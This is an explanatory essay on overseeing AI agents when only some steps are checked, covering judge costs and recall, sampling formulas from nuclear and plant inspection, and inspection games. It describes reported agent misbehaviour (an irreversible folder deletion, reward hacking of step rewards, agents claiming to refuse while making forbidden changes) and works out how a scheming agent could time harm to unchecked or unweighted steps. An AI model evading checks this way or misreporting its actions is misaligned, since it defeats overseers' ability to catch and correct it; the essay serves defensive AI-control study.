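# How AI agents could exploit sparse or cheap checks on their steps

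## Why are only some of an agent's steps checked, and what gap does that leave?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Each action, including its text or tool call, is a step, and all the steps on one task form a trajectory. People who run agents use a judge to score whether single steps or whole trajectories are acceptable. The judge may be a person but is often another AI model. Careful judging takes money and time, and an agent may take hundreds of steps, so overseers often judge only some of them, which is called sparse oversight. A harmful step can then go unchecked or be checked only by a weak judge.

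Suppose a firm asks a coding agent to fix its billing program, which charges customers in some time zones a day late. The agent spends about the first 40 steps opening files and searching for the code that handles dates. It writes a test that reproduces the fault, changes two functions, runs the tests and finds that something else has broken. Around step 140 the disk fills up, and the agent deletes a folder to make room. At step 200 every test passes, and the agent reports that it has finished. Most of these steps are dull to read, but the deletion is the one that matters if the folder held the only copy of something.

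Two hundred steps is fairly long for a single repair, but not for agent work in general. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) reports an average of 28 steps on SWE-bench, a standard set of real software repairs, and the longest of its 2,518 collected trajectories reached 200. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), most set-ups had medians between about 40 and 108 turns on the same kind of task. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) reports a median of 2,347 steps on its benchmark of 20 large software projects. It also reports 187 for ordinary SWE-bench, several times what others count, so researchers evidently don't all define a step the same way.

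Judging only the finished result can miss unsafe steps. The full disk example comes from a real run that Rahman and colleagues describe, in which the agent cleared the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the benchmark scored the run as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, few for the number of runs, but three quarters of them were irreversible. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. A mid-sized model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. Real trajectories are much messier than this small scripted simulation,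 but a judge that sees just the result can only guess whether a run contains a fault that left the result unchanged.

### The cost of judging every step

A step rarely makes sense alone. Whether deleting a folder is harmless depends on what the agent saw in it sixty steps earlier, so a judge of step *k* ought to read steps 1 to *k*. Say each step adds *c* tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write and by which providers bill. A judge that reads the full history at each of *n* steps then reads

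*c* + 2*c* + … + *nc* = *c* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. With 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to 20.1 million, about a hundred times the 200,000 tokens of a single reading at the end. At $5 per million input tokens, which Desai and colleagues list as the price of both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the single reading costs $1 and the step-by-step reading about $100, before the judge has written a word.

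Caching reduces this considerably, because a provider can store the model's processed form of the earlier text and reuse it. In the logs behind *SeekJudge* (2026), a framework for judging computer-use agents, the system processed only the new tokens at each turn, and the paper's cost model counts the reused text as free. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues argue that going over stored text still uses energy. They logged ten weeks of one engineer's work with a coding agent and found that 94.8% of all tokens were rereadings of stored context. The amount reread at each turn grew from about 70,000 tokens early in a session to 372,000 near its end. Using an energy model rather than meter readings, they estimate that a typical request takes 3.7 watt-hours for going over the stored text, and would take a further 9.3 if the model had to process it afresh. These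 figures are for an agent, not its judge, but a judge that followed the same session would have the same history to read.

Then there is the judge's own thinking. The strongest judges are reasoning models, which write out an analysis before they give a verdict. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, compared such a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, with a "decision model", a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and writes no text. Both looked for errors in the same sampled items, where an item is one whole task with all its steps. At October 2026 prices the costs were:

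| | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 items | $10.70–27.20 | $0.06–0.73 |
| Median time per item | 7.3–10.3 seconds | 0.25–0.32 seconds |

The judge cost only one to three cents an item, but it made one request per item, and at least one of the four test sets consists of short reasoning problems. Checking a step in a 200-step repair with a long history could cost more. The delay may be the bigger obstacle. If the agent had to wait seven to ten seconds for approval before each of 200 steps, the run would take about 24 to 34 minutes longer. The decision model would add about a minute, and at the price Fan and colleagues paid during training, $0.039 per thousand steps, scoring the whole run would cost less than a cent. Overseers can therefore check every step quickly, but they would struggle to find the time and money to check every step carefully. This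 comparison covers price and speed, not accuracy. In the training runs, the decision model could also see from the log whether the task had ended in success, which an overseer cannot know in the middle of a run.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another way to save money in *OSWorld-Pro*, where they needed labels for each step of 305 computer-use trajectories that averaged 55 steps. Their first design sent a separate request for every pairing of a step with a part of the task. Their second went through the steps in order, one request at a time, which was slow and made the judge process much of the same information again. Their final design put the entire trajectory, including screenshots, into one request. Judging all 305 this way cost between about $10 and $250, depending on the model and how long it reasoned, while people needed 5 to 20 hours for each task. But a request that covers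 the whole trajectory can be sent only after the trajectory ends, so the firm would learn that the agent had deleted the folder too late to stop it.

Some researchers check agents during a run with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that its probe takes 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds, while a call to a language-model judge takes one to three seconds. Judging also adds time to training. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a judge that scored each round of a search agent's work lengthened training from 8.8 hours on four processors to 11.7 hours on five. The paper calls this a moderate increase of 33%, which is correct for elapsed time, but processor-hours rose by about two thirds.

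### How well step judges agree with people

Careful checking is harder to justify because AI judges are not reliably right. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had AI judges check customer-service and coding trajectories step by step, given the history up to each step, and then had data scientists review every error the judges flagged. For the best judge, the reviewers agreed about 88% of the time that there was an error at the flagged step, and about 65% of the time that the judge had also explained it correctly. Longer reasoning helped a lot. Reviewers rejected 187 of one model's 453 flags at low reasoning effort, and 68 of its 430 flags at high effort.

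But the reviewers saw only what the judges had flagged, so the 88% measures precision, the share of flags that are right. It doesn't measure recall, the share of harmful or faulty steps that a judge flags when it sees them, which matters more to an overseer worried about harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on AI judges generally, because studies of agreement test whether a judge ranks answers as a person would but don't measure what it misses.

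Finding errors from scratch is much harder. When Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models complete trajectories and asked for the first mistake, the best of them found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Human annotators did not always agree either, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Stronger models have since come out, so today's figures may be better. A small model of four billion parameters that the researchers trained for this task did better than the large ones, so a model that costs little to run need not be a bad judge if it has been trained on the kind of mistake it will meet.

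The newer judges in Wang and colleagues' study come closer to human performance, though on easier questions. Averaged over four labels per step, the best judge scored 82.0 out of 100, against 95.4 for a second human annotator, and the cheapest set-up scored 71.0. The best judge was nearly as good as people at naming the part of the task that a step served. It was much worse than people at telling whether the step had made any progress (74.7 against 94.1). That question requires judgement and is probably closer to what an overseer wants to know.

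### Three ways to economise, and what each leaves open

With *sampling*, the overseer picks some steps and judges only those. If a judge looks at 20 of the billing agent's 200 steps, chosen at random, the deletion has a one in ten chance of being among them (the next section works out these odds in detail). Sampling can also miss harm that is spread across several steps. Suppose the agent loosens the permissions on a folder at step 35 so that a test can read it, copies some real customer records there as test data at step 90, and uploads the folder along with the test report at step 170. A judge who drew one of these steps and, to save work, read little of the history before it would have little reason to object.

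*Checking at intervals* puts checkpoints at set places in the trajectory, say every 25 steps. The deletion at step 140 then falls between the checkpoints at 125 and 150. A judge that reads everything since step 125 will find it at step 150, ten steps late. The firm can still reverse a bad edit by then, but it can't recover a deleted file that had no other copy. A judge that looks only at the current step may find nothing. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the last step looked correct on its own. Checking at intervals therefore leaves a harmful step undetected until at least the next checkpoint, and the risk is greater if the agent can tell when that checkpoint is due.

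The last way to save compute is a cascade, in which a first judge that uses little compute checks every step and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger judge. *Signals and Queries* (2026) shows why firms like the idea. The task was to identify which of 36 company policies applied to each turn of a conversation. Asking a language model about each policy took 36 calls and about 69,000 tokens per turn, while a simple filter needed one small request and 37 millionths of a second of computing. The filter was less precise than the language model, and the paper suggests adding a stronger judge after it where precision matters. The second judge can dismiss the first judge's false alarms, but it can't correct its misses, because it never receives the steps that the first judge fails to flag. The cascade therefore misses every kind of unsafe step that the first judge can't recognise, and its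 recall can be no higher than the first judge's. In Rahman and colleagues' audit, a simple text-pattern search, which uses about as little compute as any first judge could, missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

### Honest error, learned habit and scheming

Harmful steps can go unchecked for quite different reasons. The agent that deleted the experiment seems to have misjudged the folder's value. An honest error like this goes unchecked by chance, and the agent need not know that checks exist. Such errors also tend to be followed by others. In the software runs of Rahman and colleagues, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, so an overseer who misses the first mistake will often have another chance to notice a problem.

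Training can teach an agent to exploit a check without the agent needing to understand it. Fan and colleagues trained a small model on household tasks in a text game and tested a crude rule for rewarding individual steps. A step got no credit if it was invalid, changed nothing or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and full credit otherwise. The agent soon dropped the useless actions that the rule could recognise. But it also began looking around, listing what it carried and examining things. These actions didn't help with the task, but training reinforced them because they earned full credit. After 60 rounds of training, the agent solved 11.7% of the validation tasks, compared with 32.0% for an agent trained without credit for individual steps.

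Scheming means pursuing aims the overseer would reject while hiding this from the overseer. It is the only one of the three that requires the agent to reason about the checks. The agent must have some idea of which steps a judge will see, or how good the judge is, and act accordingly. Part of that ability already exists. Leading models are increasingly able to recognise when someone is testing them and to adjust their behaviour, according to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of the report *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026). This alone is not scheming, because a model may recognise a test without having a hidden aim.

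The three causes can look the same from outside. Desai and colleagues found that agents tried to exploit the environment or the program that checks the work in 13.8% of runs on their benchmark, a figure that counts attempts regardless of cause. But the choice of defence depends heavily on the cause. Checking every tenth step works about as well against honest errors as checking a random tenth of the steps, but a schemer that knows the schedule may be able to misbehave only on the steps that go unchecked. Researchers in AI control, who study how to stay safe even if a model works against its overseers, plan for this worst case without claiming that today's models behave this way. The experts interviewed for the institute's report disagreed on whether watching an agent's actions and adding safeguards of this kind will be enough to prevent harm.

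## How likely is a random check to catch a harmful step?

Suppose the overseer of the billing agent gives every step the same one in ten chance of a check. This is a random audit, so the agent cannot predict which steps a judge will see. The deletion at step 140 goes uncaught if the overseer does not select it, or if the judge checks it and finds nothing wrong. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) divides nuclear inspection in the same way, into the probability of selecting a defective item and the probability that the measurement then identifies the defect.

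Call the share of steps checked *s* and the judge's recall *r*. The overseer catches a single harmful step with probability *sr* and misses it with probability 1 − *sr*. If the agent takes *k* harmful steps, and each has its own independent chance of escaping, all of them escape with probability (1 − *sr*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *sr*)^*k*.

With *s* = 10% and *r* = 0.8, the chance of at least one catch is 8% for one harmful step, 57% for ten and 92% for thirty. Random sampling is therefore much more likely to catch harm that an agent repeats than a single decisive act. If the judge checks the sampled steps during the run, an agent that repeats harm still takes an average of 1/0.08 = 12.5 harmful steps by the first catch.

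Doubling the share of steps checked to 20% raises the chance of catching at least one of ten harmful steps from 57% to 83%, but raises the chance of catching a single harmful step only from 8% to 16%. Checking every step would catch the single harmful step 80% of the time, because the judge's recall is 80%.

The formula also assumes that the judge's misses are independent, which is optimistic. Suppose the judge always recognises four out of five kinds of harm and never recognises the fifth. Its average recall is still 0.8. But if the agent repeats one kind of harm thirty times, the chance of catching it at least once is 77%, not the 92% given by the formula, and more repetition can't raise that chance above 80%.

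Recall is also hard to measure. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to have people grade, for each benchmark, 25 transcripts that its scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not, because a random sample was expected to contain hardly any true violations. Finding 100 confirmed violations was still difficult, and the paper's estimates of recall had wide margins of error.

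### How many steps to check

An overseer with a fixed budget will usually draw a set number of steps, *n* out of *N*, and never the same one twice. Suppose *D* of the *N* steps are harmful and the judge recognises every harmful step it sees. The first harmful step lies outside the sample with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it does, the second lies outside with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The exact chance of missing all *D* is the product

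(*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *D* + 1)/(*N* − *D* + 1).

For 20 checks on a 200-step run with ten harmful steps, this formula gives a 66% chance of catching at least one harmful step. The simpler formula, with a perfect judge, gives 65%.

No factor in the product is larger than the first, so the chance of missing everything is at most (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a complete miss that the overseer will accept, and solving for *n* gives a sample-size rule:

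*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, use this rule, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) derives from the exact form. The rule tends to call for more checks than necessary, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr) reports that the exact calculation never saves more than three in the cases that matter for safeguards. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) gives a training example with 100 items, in which a violator would have to falsify 15 and the inspectors want a 50% chance of finding one. The rule gives 100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/15)) = 4.5, so they check five. The exact form also gives five, because five checks succeed 56% of the time and four only 48%.

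People who inspect plant shipments for pests have the same problem. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard under the International Plant Protection Convention, lists exact sample sizes, and its figures for a shipment of 200 units apply equally to a 200-step run:

| Harmful steps among 200 | Checks for an 80% chance | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
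| 1 | 160 | 190 | 198 |
| 2 | 111 | 155 | 180 |
| 4 | 66 | 105 | 136 |
| 10 | 30 | 51 | 73 |

These figures assume a perfect judge, and IPPC warns inspectors against assuming that. To allow for misses, its method multiplies the number of defects by the recall, the share of defects that the judge recognizes when it checks them. With a recall of 0.8, ten harmful steps count as eight, so 63 checks are needed instead of 52 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If there is only one harmful step, that judge can't reach a 95% chance with any number of checks.

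Overseers often check a fixed percentage of steps, such as 2%, but whether this makes sense depends on whether the harm recurs. EPPO's *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), a European and Mediterranean plant-health standard, considers trucks on which one box in ten is infested. Checking 2% of the boxes has a 19% chance of finding the problem on a truck of 100 boxes and a 99.8% chance on a truck of 3,000. A 95% chance requires checking 25 boxes on the small truck or 29 on the large one. So if harm recurs at a steady rate, the chance of catching it depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the length of the run. If only one step is harmful, the length matters a great deal. Twenty checks have a 10% chance of including that step in a 200-step run, and less than 1% in a run of 2,347 steps, the median that Desai and colleagues report for large software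 projects.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question laboratory staff about research that AI systems helped to produce, to find out whether anyone still understands it. The proposal relies on the favourable case for random checks, in which failures are common. If staff would fail a quarter of the audits, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

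Checking whole stretches of a run can reduce reading, but it is less likely to catch harmful steps when they are clustered than when they are scattered. Rahman and colleagues found that agents' errors tend to follow one another. If the 200 steps are divided into ten stretches of 20 and all ten harmful steps fall in the same stretch, a perfect judge who reads one stretch at random has a 10% chance of finding any. The chance is 66% if the judge reads 20 steps drawn one by one. Drawing steps singly may require more reading, though, because the judge still needs the earlier history to understand each step.

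### Mixing quick checks with precise ones

Safeguards inspectors can make a rough check by tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right, or a more exact one by sending a sample to a laboratory. Geist classifies defects by how much material is missing from an item. Quick instruments detect when all or most of it is gone, more exact readings detect the loss of a sizeable part, and laboratory analysis is needed to detect the loss of a small fraction.

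If inspectors used only the quick test, a violator could take slightly less from each container than the test can detect. In an example from the IAEA manual, tipping a container reveals a theft only when more than half of the contents are gone. A violator who wants the equivalent of 15 full containers could take half from each of 30, and tipping would not expose it. But a random sample is more likely to include one of 30 defective containers than one of 15. For a 50% chance of picking at least one defective container out of 200, the sample-size rule requires ten checks if 15 are defective and only five if 30 are. Inspectors therefore need some precise measurements, but only a few. For a similar store of 200 items, Geist's example plan has six quick measurements, three intermediate ones and one precise one.

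An overseer of AI agents could copy the inspectors' plan by having a quick judge look at many steps and a careful judge look at a few. However, the plan depends on the violator needing a fixed total, so that stealing less each time means stealing more often. Agents don't always face that trade-off. For example, changing one digit of a bank account number looks like a small edit but may do all the damage at once. The few careful checks are then as likely to miss the act as any other small sample, unless the overseer can combine weak evidence from other steps.

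### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the judge checks 20 of the billing agent's 200 steps and finds nothing wrong. EPPO puts the limit plainly: sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that infestation lies below some level, with a stated confidence. To find that level, ask how high the rate of harm could be before a clean result becomes implausible. If each check has a chance *p* of finding harm, *n* checks all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

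*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Drug safety researchers call this approximation the rule of three. They use it when a trial shows no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For 20 clean checks, the bound is 14%. If the judge's recall is 0.8, the bound rises to 17%, because the judge may have missed some harmful steps. Even with a perfect judge, a run with 26 harmful steps out of 200 would pass 20 random checks slightly more than 5% of the time.

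*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients researchers studied, and for how long. In financial auditing, a clean sample can mislead in two ways. *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), from Australia's auditing standards board, calls the danger of drawing an unlucky sample "sampling risk" and the danger of misreading the evidence "non-sampling risk". A larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

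Both problems appear in tests of AI agents. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on office tasks, repeating each task mostly eight or 16 times, and checked for damage by comparing the database before and after each run. No model caused damage in every run of any task. In the first group of models, 13 pairings of a model with a task led to damage at least once, and a single run of such a pairing had, on average, an 80% chance of being clean. (The average was 57.5% in a second group, but that group had only five such pairings.) The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on just one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test of that task would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Even after eight clean runs, the 95% interval that Khurdi uses allows a damage rate of up to 37%. Agents from one model family also made a forbidden change while saying they had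 refused, so a judge who trusted the transcript would have passed those runs.

Detecting rare events reliably takes a large sample. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, applies the same calculation to a different kind of event. If 96 runs contain no such event, auditors can be 99% confident that the rate is below 4.7%. But if the true rate were 1%, a set of 96 runs would still contain no events 38% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1.2% takes 384 runs without an event.

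When harm is rare, many flags can be false even if the checker seldom makes mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to estimate what share of views on the image-sharing site Pinterest goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of its flags are false. An overseer who counted flags without reviewing them would then think harm was nearly twice as common as it is.

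### Weighting the sample by stakes

If an overseer samples steps uniformly, most checks fall on steps that could do little damage, such as opening a file. A violator also has no reason to spread harm evenly. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models one who faces items of different sizes and empties as few as possible. An agent trying to do harm could likewise pick the steps with the highest stakes, and the overseer can respond by sampling those steps more often. Auditors do something similar when they sample by value. The AUASB standard lets them sample units of money instead of invoices, which makes a $10,000 invoice a hundred times as likely to be selected as a $100 one.

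Say ten of the billing agent's 200 steps are high-stakes, because they delete files, change permissions or send data out. The overseer still pays for 20 checks on average, but makes each high-stakes step ten times as likely to come up as an ordinary one. The chance of drawing a given high-stakes step rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance for an ordinary step falls to 6.9%. With a recall of 0.8, the chances of a catch change as follows:

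| Harm in the run | Uniform sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| One high-stakes step | 8% | 55% |
| One ordinary step | 8% | 5.5% |
| Ten ordinary steps | 57% | 43% |

Weighting checks toward high-stakes steps seems worthwhile if the overseer has judged the stakes correctly. At the extreme, the overseer would check every irreversible action. Other steps get weaker protection, though, and an agent that knew the weights could do its harm there instead.

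Weighting checks toward high-stakes steps also makes it harder to estimate how common harm is overall. Those steps are overrepresented in the sample, so the overseer has to weight each result by the inverse of its step's chance of selection. A few ordinary steps then carry most of the weight, which makes the estimate noisier. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, the 20 weighted checks estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 14 uniform ones would.

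Dobi and colleagues have run a system of this kind every day for over a year. They multiply an item's number of views by a risk score from another model, after adding a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. The score affects only an item's chance of selection, not whether it counts as a violation. In their simulations, relying moderately on the score worked well, but precision fell sharply when they relied on it much more. If checkers simply target suspicious places, however, nobody knows each item's chance of selection, so nobody can correct for it. The IPPC accepts targeting for finding a particular pest, but not for making claims about the whole shipment.

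Random sampling gives an unbiased but noisy estimate when defects are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that, in theory, the best scheme would draw only defective items, but an overseer who could do that would not need to sample. In practice, the overseer gives more weight to items that seem likely to be defective, and those weights can be wrong about the step that matters. A rule that gives extra weight to deletions would make a check more likely for the folder that the billing agent cleared, but perhaps not for an ordinary-looking edit to the date code that overcharges thousands of customers. The paper proposes dividing the items into groups first and applying the weights within each group, which limits the damage from bad weights. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to follow signs of risk where failures are rare,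 but also to choose some audits at random to track trends.

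## What does an agent gain from knowing when checks come?

An agent that knows which steps a judge will check can do harm on the others. Unless the judge also reads the earlier steps, scheduled checks catch none of it, although they use as many resources as random checks would.

An agent may not know exactly when checks will come. It may know only how many to expect, or notice each one only as it happens. The value of such knowledge can be calculated using inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector with few inspections facing someone who may break a rule. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces these games to Cold War work on arms control, particularly a game that Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation described in 1962.

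### Dresher's game

Dresher's inspector has *m* inspections to spread over *n* periods. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the violator simultaneously decides whether to break the rule. The violator breaks the rule at most once. It gains 1 if the inspector misses the violation, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it never breaks the rule. The inspector's payoff is the opposite. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period but reveals nothing about earlier periods. The violator can count the inspections as they happen. For an AI agent, a period could be a single step.

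Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and let *p* be the chance that the inspector inspects in the first period. A violator who acts at once expects (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. A violator who waits sees whether the inspection has been used. If it has, with probability *p*, the second period is safe and worth 1. If it hasn't, the inspector will inspect in the second period, so the violator behaves and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth *p*. The inspector minimizes the value of the violator's better option by making the two options equal. Setting 1 − 2*p* = *p* gives *p* = 1/3, and the violator expects 1/3 either way.

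Longer games yield to the same method, because every period leads to a shorter game whose value is already known. A general solution comes from von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, and let

S(*n*, *m*) = C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*).

With Dresher's payoffs, the violator's expected payoff is C(*n* − 1, *m*) / S(*n*, *m*) if both sides play optimally. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability S(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / S(*n*, *m*), then apply the same formula to the remaining periods and inspections.

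With ten periods and three inspections, S(10, 3) = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176. The violator's expected payoff is 84/176, or about 0.48, and the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 46/176, or about 0.26. If the inspector inspects in that period, the violator's expected payoff rises to 0.61, because only two inspections remain for nine periods. If not, it falls to 0.43.

### What the violator learns by watching

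The value of 0.48 depends on what the violator can see. With the same three inspections in ten periods, other assumptions give quite different results:

| What the violator knows | Inspector's plan | Violator expects |
|---|---|---|
| The dates in advance | Any fixed schedule | 1 |
| Which inspections have taken place | Every set of three dates equally likely | 0.70 |
| Which inspections have taken place | The best plan in Dresher's game | 0.48 |
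| Only that there are three inspections | Every set of three dates equally likely | 0.40 |

A violator who knows the inspection dates can act in a period with no inspection and always succeed. One who knows only the number of inspections faces a 30% risk of being caught in any period. If success counts as 1 and being caught as −1, that violator's expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

If that violator can also watch the inspections happen, it can wait until all three are over and then act safely. With equally likely dates, this works seven times in ten, failing only when the third inspection falls in the last period, and the inspector never catches anything. The best plan in Dresher's game reduces this advantage by holding inspections back. With a single inspection for ten periods, for instance, the inspector should give each of the first nine periods a 1/11 chance of being inspected and the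 last period a 2/11 chance. But holding back leaves the early periods less protected, which is why the violator still expects 0.48 rather than 0.40.

Even with more inspections, a violator who can count them can expect to gain from breaking the rule. With five inspections in ten periods, the expected payoff is about 0.20. It would be zero if the violator couldn't see the inspections, because success and failure would be equally likely.

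An overseer of AI agents can avoid this by hiding the checks or by not fixing their number. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish on-site inspections, which the inspected party can observe, from remote surveillance, which it may not notice. A judge that reads a copy of the log is like remote surveillance, unless the agent must wait for its approval. For the second option, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections with a public randomising device. If each of the ten periods has its own independent 30% chance of an inspection, past inspections reveal nothing about future ones, and the violator expects 0.40 even if it sees every one. The number of inspections then varies, and about 5% of runs would need six or more, but a firm with many agents could easily handle this variation.

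Inspectors also have to act without knowing whether a violation has already gone undetected. Von Stengel proves that they don't need to know, because the best inspection probabilities are the same however many violations the other side intends and however many have succeeded, provided that the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. If each violation is worth 1, the violator expects to gain 0.80 from the ten-period game when it plans two violations, and 1.19 when it breaks the rule as often as it can. If it knew the inspection schedule, it could succeed seven times.

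### Announcing the odds but not the dates

An inspector who keeps the dates of inspections secret may do better by announcing their odds and sticking to them. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership. It makes no difference in Dresher's original game, where one side's loss is always the other's gain. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that each side in such a game can secure its best result even after revealing its probabilities.

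But inspectors would usually rather nobody broke the rule than catch someone breaking it. Suppose the inspector loses 1 for a missed violation, 0.5 for a caught one, and nothing if the rule is obeyed. In the ten-period game, von Stengel's formulas give the inspector an expected loss of 0.84 if it makes no commitment, and 0.48 if it announces its inspection probabilities and keeps to them.

The probabilities are the same in both cases. They make breaking the rule and waiting equally attractive, and an inspector who raised them very slightly would make waiting strictly better. So the violator obeys as long as any inspections remain and breaks the rule once they have run out, which means the inspector never catches anyone. The expected loss of 0.48 is now the chance that the third inspection comes before the tenth period.

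A promise to inspect is hard to keep because an inspector who expects to find nothing is tempted to save the money, and a violator who suspects this has no reason to obey. Von Stengel therefore imagines using a roulette wheel, or another device with verifiable odds, to determine whether an inspection takes place. A firm could likewise use a random number generator to choose which steps to check, hide its output from the agent, and publish the rate of checks. It would also need to avoid a final run of steps that the agent knows won't be checked, for example by making a separate random choice for each step.

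### When the risk of a check deters

How high do the odds have to be? Let *q* be the chance that the overseer detects a violation, *g* the violator's gain from success, and *F* the penalty on detection. Breaking the rule is then worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* on average. This is zero or less, so that the violator has nothing to gain, when

*q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*).

The overseer must detect half of all violations if the penalty equals the gain, but only one in ten if the penalty is nine times the gain.

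An overseer must check more steps if its judge misses some violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the threshold inspection rate for deterrence as *g*/(*g* + *F*), where *g* is the violator's gain and *F* is the penalty, divided by the chance that an inspection uncovers the violation. For an AI judge, that chance is its recall. With a recall of 0.8 and a penalty equal to the gain, the overseer must check 62.5% of steps. If it checks only 10%, the penalty has to be 11.5 times the gain. If the penalty is less than a quarter of the gain, even checking every step with this judge won't deter the violator.

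An overseer with too few checks to deter harm at every step may still be able to deter it at some. Suppose that deterrence requires at least a 50% chance of a check, the judge is perfect, and the overseer can make 20 checks on a 200-step run. Spread evenly, the checks give each step a 10% chance of being checked, which deters nothing. If the overseer instead announces that it will check a particular 40 steps with a probability of 50%, it can deter harm at those steps. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes a similar argument about deterring speeding and applies it to schools. Pupils who find learning difficult should know exactly what the test requires, because a small chance of a question on any given topic may not be enough to make them study. Concentrating the checks leaves the other 160 steps unprotected, so it makes sense only if the overseer knows which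 steps can do serious damage.

Heavier penalties may also achieve less than the formula suggests. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite an argument by Tsebelis that a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law rather than how often people break it. If the penalty seems to deter violations, the inspector can check less often. A firm that cut its checks after months of clean runs might make the same mistake. One way to avoid it is to commit to a rate of checking in advance.

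### Would a penalty mean anything to an AI model?

For a tax evader, the gain and the penalty are both sums of money. For an AI agent, it is not obvious that the penalty *F* corresponds to anything. A firm that catches an agent can stop the run, undo its work, retrain the model or withdraw it, but how much that matters to the agent depends on its aims. An agent whose aims end with the current task loses something if the run is stopped, but nothing if the model is retrained next month. For an agent with longer-term aims, retraining could be the greater loss, because the retrained model might no longer share those aims. An agent that deletes a folder by mistake isn't weighing gains against penalties at all.

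If the penalty *F* is zero, only guaranteed detection deters a violation, and no sampling scheme can guarantee it, but random checks are still useful. In von Stengel's solution for ten periods and three inspections without a penalty, every set of inspection dates is equally likely, and the violator's expected payoff is 0.70, which is its chance of success. Watching the inspections no longer helps the violator, since it has no penalty to avoid. The violation therefore fails three times in ten, whereas it would always succeed if the agent knew the dates in advance. This is probably the best reply to doubts about penalties, because it assumes nothing about the agent's motives.

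Another reply is that incentives can work on an agent that never thinks about them. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also model a large population whose members don't calculate, but switch to whatever behaviour seems to be working for others. Training an AI model similarly makes behaviour with higher rewards more common, so a low score can act as a penalty whether or not the model cares about it. If checks are sparse, though, training may instead teach the agent to exploit the gaps between them.

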